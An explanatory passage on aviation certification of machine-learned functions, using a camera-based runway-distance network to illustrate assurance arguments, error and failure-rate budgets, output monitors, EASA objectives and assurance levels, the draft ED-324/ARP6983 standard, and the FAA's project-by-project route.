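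### Why graphics processors are harder

A graphics processor could run a camera network much faster, but it makes the output and timing harder to predict. As in training, the order in which numbers are added can vary from run to run, so the same frozen network can give slightly different outputs for the same image. *TAO* (2025) also attributes such variation to how operations are merged and work is scheduled. Existing software can remove this variation, but it is considerably slower and takes considerable engineering effort.

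The processor's software library may also choose between several convolution methods with different rounding errors. On a simple processor, the team can write one loop, inspect the machine code and fix the order of every addition. On a graphics processor, much of this depends on drivers, libraries and scheduling hardware whose details manufacturers often do not publish, so the applicant may lack the evidence that DO-178C requires.

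Worst-case timing is difficult for similar reasons, because thousands of operations compete for the same memory. Even with four ordinary cores, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues measured heavy interference when the cores loaded the input image together, and their calculation accounts for interference only by adding a margin. They report that safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once because of certification costs, and that aviation isn't yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

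An error bound could solve part of the problem. The bound for a sum of products holds for any order of addition, so an applicant would not need to know which order the graphics processor uses. It would not automatically cover a convolution method that calculates different products, so the applicant would still have to fix the method and the library version. The bound also would not help with timing.

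## How the evidence is used in an approval

To get an approval, the applicant has to combine the evidence into an argument that the aircraft is safe with the learned function installed, because no single proof or test result is enough. The authority then has to agree that the evidence is sufficient. EASA has written general objectives for this purpose, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far worked mainly through individual projects.

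### An argument for the runway network

An assurance argument starts with one claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and records what each piece of evidence assumes. Suppose the runway network shows pilots their distance from the runway in good weather, and the safety assessment classes an undetected error of more than 10% as a major failure, which makes the function DAL C. With one landing per two-hour flight, the top claim is that such an error occurs on at most one landing in 50,000.

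| Claim | Objectives | Main evidence | Assumption that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalisation:** errors on new landings are as rare as declared | LM-04, LM-14 | Tests on landings at airports kept out of training | The test landings resemble those in service |
| **Model stability:** noise and blur move a corner by less than their allowance | LM-12 | Perturbation tests and gradient searches across the ODD, local proofs around sampled images | Untested images behave like the tested ones near them |
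| **Robustness:** the output stays acceptable in adverse conditions | LM-13 | Edge and corner cases, images from just outside the ODD | The testers included the damaging combinations, and synthetic images resemble real ones |
| **Learning algorithm stability:** retraining gives models that behave alike | LM-11 | Repeated training runs, compared in each condition | The runs varied whatever a later retraining will change |
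| **Preservation:** the inference model behaves like the trained model | IMP-06, IMP-09, IMP-10 | A bound on conversion error, tests repeated on the aircraft computer | The tested program and processor match the installed ones |
| **Protection:** other software stops most wrong outputs | SRM-02 | Complete approaches, with some failures created in a simulator | The network and its monitor fail for different reasons |

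Only the generalisation and protection claims give a failure rate. Stability and robustness support applying the test results to untested images, and preservation supports applying them to the program that runs on the aircraft. Evidence of learning algorithm stability mainly helps with finding weak conditions and retraining.

Several claims also share one error budget. At 300 metres, the landing system tolerates an error of three pixels at each near corner. The applicant might allow 1.8 pixels for the network's ordinary error, 0.8 for noise and blur, and 0.4 for conversion. If the team later switches to 8-bit numbers and the conversion error rises to 0.7 pixels, the total could reach 3.3. The function would miss its requirement even though the trained model had passed all its tests.

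The failure rate also needs a budget, and part of the rate depends on how crews use the system. Suppose one landing in 500 goes outside the ODD, the input monitor misses 1% of these, and the network is wrong on half of those it misses. The result is one undetected error in 100,000 landings, half the permitted rate of one in 50,000. If crews go outside the ODD on one landing in 100 instead, the rate rises to one in 20,000, or 2.5 times the limit, with no change to the network.

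The team can also use the table to decide what to repeat after a change. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a new inference platform calls for an impact analysis, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. A new processor mainly affects the preservation claim, while a new camera can affect every claim because the images change and the team will probably have to retrain the model.

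### What monitors and backups must prove

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to fully meet the objectives on explainability and learning assurance. In that case, an applicant may add what EASA calls safety risk mitigation. Under SRM-02, other software can monitor the model's output, disable the function when necessary and return control to a traditional backup. The applicant can also let the pilot switch the function off. These measures cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or information security.

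EASA's explainability objectives also include monitoring in flight. The system should check that its inputs stay within the declared ranges and distribution, its outputs stay within their performance limits, and the model's confidence is high enough.

An output monitor for the runway network could be a short conventional program, which engineers can verify under DO-178C. At 65 metres per second and ten frames per second, the distance to the runway should fall by 6.5 metres per frame. The monitor would easily detect a sudden error of 30 metres. It might miss an error that grows by half a metre per frame and reaches 30 metres after six seconds. Such an error looks like a speed change of five metres per second, and a monitor that relies on airspeed could not distinguish it from wind.

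A comparison with satellite navigation would catch the slow error. But an airline may want camera guidance for times when satellite signals are jammed, and the monitor would then have no reference. If the reference is always available and accurate enough to catch every important error, the aircraft may not need the network. Monitoring is most useful when a rough check can catch dangerous errors but cannot replace the network.

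The applicant must also justify the monitor's assumed detection rate. A network that fails on one landing in 500 just meets the limit if the monitor misses 1% of those failures. But a dirty lens might cause a tenth of the network's failures, and a monitor that uses the same image might miss half of these. If it still misses 1% of the rest, it misses 5.9% of all failures, and the system fails almost six times as often as permitted. EASA therefore expects the safety assessment to cover the monitor and, where necessary, to require independence between the monitor and the model.

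Disabling the function can itself create a hazard. On a three-degree approach at 65 metres per second, an aircraft at 200 feet is about 18 seconds from the ground. The applicant has to show that the backup or the pilot can take over in that time. The applicant also has to count false alarms, because each one may lead to an unnecessary go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

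The hybrid collision-avoidance system does not have to detect failures in flight because its stored exceptions cover them, but the runway network has no such backup.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, arguing that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The runway network would probably fail this test however good its monitor was, because engineers cannot explain what its weights do. EASA's approach is more convincing when a simple program can check a function's outputs than when only another network can.

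### How the demands change with the assurance level

EASA adjusts its objectives according to the system's AI level and the assurance level of the part that contains the model. The AI level depends on how people and the system share the work. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 systems work with them and can make decisions or act under their oversight. The AI level and the assurance level are largely independent. For example, a system that outlines the runway on a display is only Level 1, but a wrong outline may still be dangerous if pilots rely on it.

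EASA's tables show, for each assurance level, whether the applicant should satisfy an objective with independent checking, should satisfy it without independent checking, or may leave it out. At DAL D, the applicant appears to be free to leave out the generalisation bounds (LM-04 and LM-14) and the analysis of the learning algorithm (LM-11). But the objectives on the trained model's stability and robustness (LM-12 and LM-13) seem to apply at every level.

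The conversion objectives seem to follow the same pattern. At DAL D, the applicant could apparently skip the evidence that conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06), but would still have to test the stability and robustness of the executable version (IMP-09 and IMP-10). If so, an applicant at DAL D mostly has to show how the installed model behaves, while the DAL C runway function needs additional evidence about how the team produced it.

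EASA will at first reject learned components that contain DAL A or B items. It says that experience with its guidance is limited and that nobody has yet established an acceptable way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. EASA would probably exclude a runway network that guided an automatic landing in fog, because an undetected error could be catastrophic.

EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component, so an applicant could not replace one DAL C network with two DAL D networks that check each other. In conventional design, a developer can sometimes divide a function between independent items and develop each to a lower level than the whole function would need. Separately trained networks often fail together, which is a good reason for EASA's stricter rule.

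The exclusion of DAL A and B depends on how severe a failure would be, however strong the evidence is. It therefore applies to both a camera network and a small network whose developer has checked every possible input. The small network has a much stronger case for an exception, although its developer would still need closed-loop evidence.

EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could collect enough failure-free hours in service for DAL B in about ten years, but would need 1,000 years for DAL A. Extending the limit to DAL A would therefore require other evidence, such as complete proofs or a conventional backup.

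### The draft industry standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for learned functions, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept DO-178C for conventional software, and they could accept the joint standard for machine learning in the same way. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised learning with models that do not change in service. Applicants cannot use the standard if the safety assessment assigns a level higher than DAL C. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

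The draft treats the model and its data processing as one unit, the machine learning constituent, which comes between the system design and the existing standards for software and hardware. The developer may split the model across several software and hardware items, so testing each item separately cannot show that the whole still behaves like the trained model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer therefore has to check this after integrating the items.

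According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A network that makes some errors can still be correct in this sense if the requirement itself includes an error rate. For example, if the runway network may misplace a corner on up to 1% of frames, a model that does so on 0.8% is correct. The standard therefore relies heavily on the system's designers to choose the right error measure and limit.

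The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information, example use cases and a study of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. Until then, applicants will have few worked examples of how much evidence the standard requires.

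### Where the European rules stand

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. For aircraft, these requirements take effect through aviation law. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* states that this rulemaking task will be based on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper. That paper's objectives on stability and robustness are therefore a reasonable guide to what the rules will require, though the wording may change.

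According to EASA, as quoted by Halldale, the proposal covers technical robustness and includes structured processes for verifying performance and robustness and for monitoring a system in service. Like the earlier guidance, the proposal initially restricts how critical a learned function may be and rules out learning during operation. Developers may still update a model offline through a controlled change process.

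AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA at first opened the proposal for comment for three months. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The first proposal contains general requirements for all of aviation, and a second will connect them to the existing rules for each domain, including aircraft certification. The runway network's developer therefore does not yet have a finished set of rules to follow.

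Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA published on 3 June 2026, is separate technical guidance and does not change the law.

Applicants can seek approval before the rules are final. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA can already handle individual projects through special conditions and Certification Review Items, using the objectives in the Concept Paper. They report that EASA had done this for several manufacturers' projects, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. An applicant on this route can agree the details with EASA early, but the final rules may require different evidence.

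### The FAA's route through individual projects

The FAA started with applications and left general standards for later. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, then published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. In the roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. The agency favours starting with low-criticality functions and gaining experience in lower-risk settings such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It will concentrate first on "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, rather than "learning" systems, which keep changing.

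When a project raises an issue that the rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant can record their agreed solution in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests a good cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is DAL D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

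Collins Aerospace first submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
- the training data, how the company collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins Aerospace then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger system, the usual assurance requirements were not relaxed for that reason. This account is partly the applicant's own, because Cofer, one of its three authors, works for Collins Aerospace.

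Recommended Cruise Level shows that an authority and an applicant can agree on how to assess a neural network within the existing framework. It is a weak precedent for the runway network because a poor altitude suggestion wastes fuel and the pilot can ignore it, whereas a wrong distance close to the ground leaves little time to react. The developer can presumably also use the original altitude algorithm to compute the correct answer for any number of test cases, which no algorithm can do for real runway images.

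Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate US and EU approaches could force applicants to certify the same system twice, at a cost that might rule out machine learning. They recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing US-EU safety agreement. They also advise developers to prepare for the stricter requirement wherever the two authorities differ.

### Credit for the process or for the final model

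The FAA's main concern is that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. The table applies them to the runway network, with EASA's closest objectives for comparison.

| FAA characteristic | Example for the runway network | Closest EASA objectives |
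|---|---|---|
| Precision | Distance between predicted and labelled corners in the data | LM-09 (performance on test data) |
| Behaviour | Correct corners inside the ODD, a defined response outside it | LM-10 (tests against requirements), LM-13 |
| Expected error | Share of new images with a corner outside its tolerance | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | A 95% confidence limit on that share | LM-04, LM-14 |
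| Sensitivity | Corner movement caused by two grey levels of noise | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Images from every part of the ODD | DM-08 (suitability of the data and the ODD) |

EASA and the FAA want much of the same evidence about the model. The clearest difference is that EASA's LM-11 concerns variation between training runs, which none of the FAA's characteristics covers. An applicant seeking approval from both could therefore use one set of tests for most of the evidence and add the analysis of the learning algorithm for EASA.

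A strong argument supports the FAA's position. The model that flies is fixed, so testers can examine it directly. A carefully documented process can still produce a faulty model. Decades of service history support the belief that disciplined development keeps errors rare in conventional software. Learned models have no comparable record, so it is hard to say how much a well-run training process improves safety.

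Interpreting measurements of the final model requires knowing how it was developed. A failure-free test is weak evidence if the developer trained the model on the test images, and nobody can reliably detect this from the weights alone. Even an authority that wants to judge only the final model therefore has to examine records of where the data came from, who had access to the data and how many models the team tried.

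Under EASA's objective for the training environment (LM-03), an applicant that claims credit for its training software must qualify it, which means showing that the software can be trusted for that purpose. Qualification is not needed if the applicant relies only on tests of the resulting model. EASA reasons similarly about AI-based tools that approved organisations use, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

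At DAL D, evidence about the final model may be enough. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue that developers can meet the existing standards at this level with an adapted process. This is plausible because DO-178C does not require structural coverage or verified low-level requirements at this level. The standard requires less because a failure would have only minor effects, not because engineers understand a DAL D network any better than a DAL C one.

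At DAL C, testing alone may no longer be practical. If the runway team has 3,000 independent landings without a failure, it can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The top claim requires one in 50,000, so the evidence falls short by a factor of 50. A monitor shown to catch 98% of the network's failures would make up the difference. Without one, the team needs more landings, or the authority has to accept that a controlled learning process makes failures rarer than the tests can show. No formula converts good process evidence into a factor of 50, so the authority would have to use its judgement, as it already does for conventional software.
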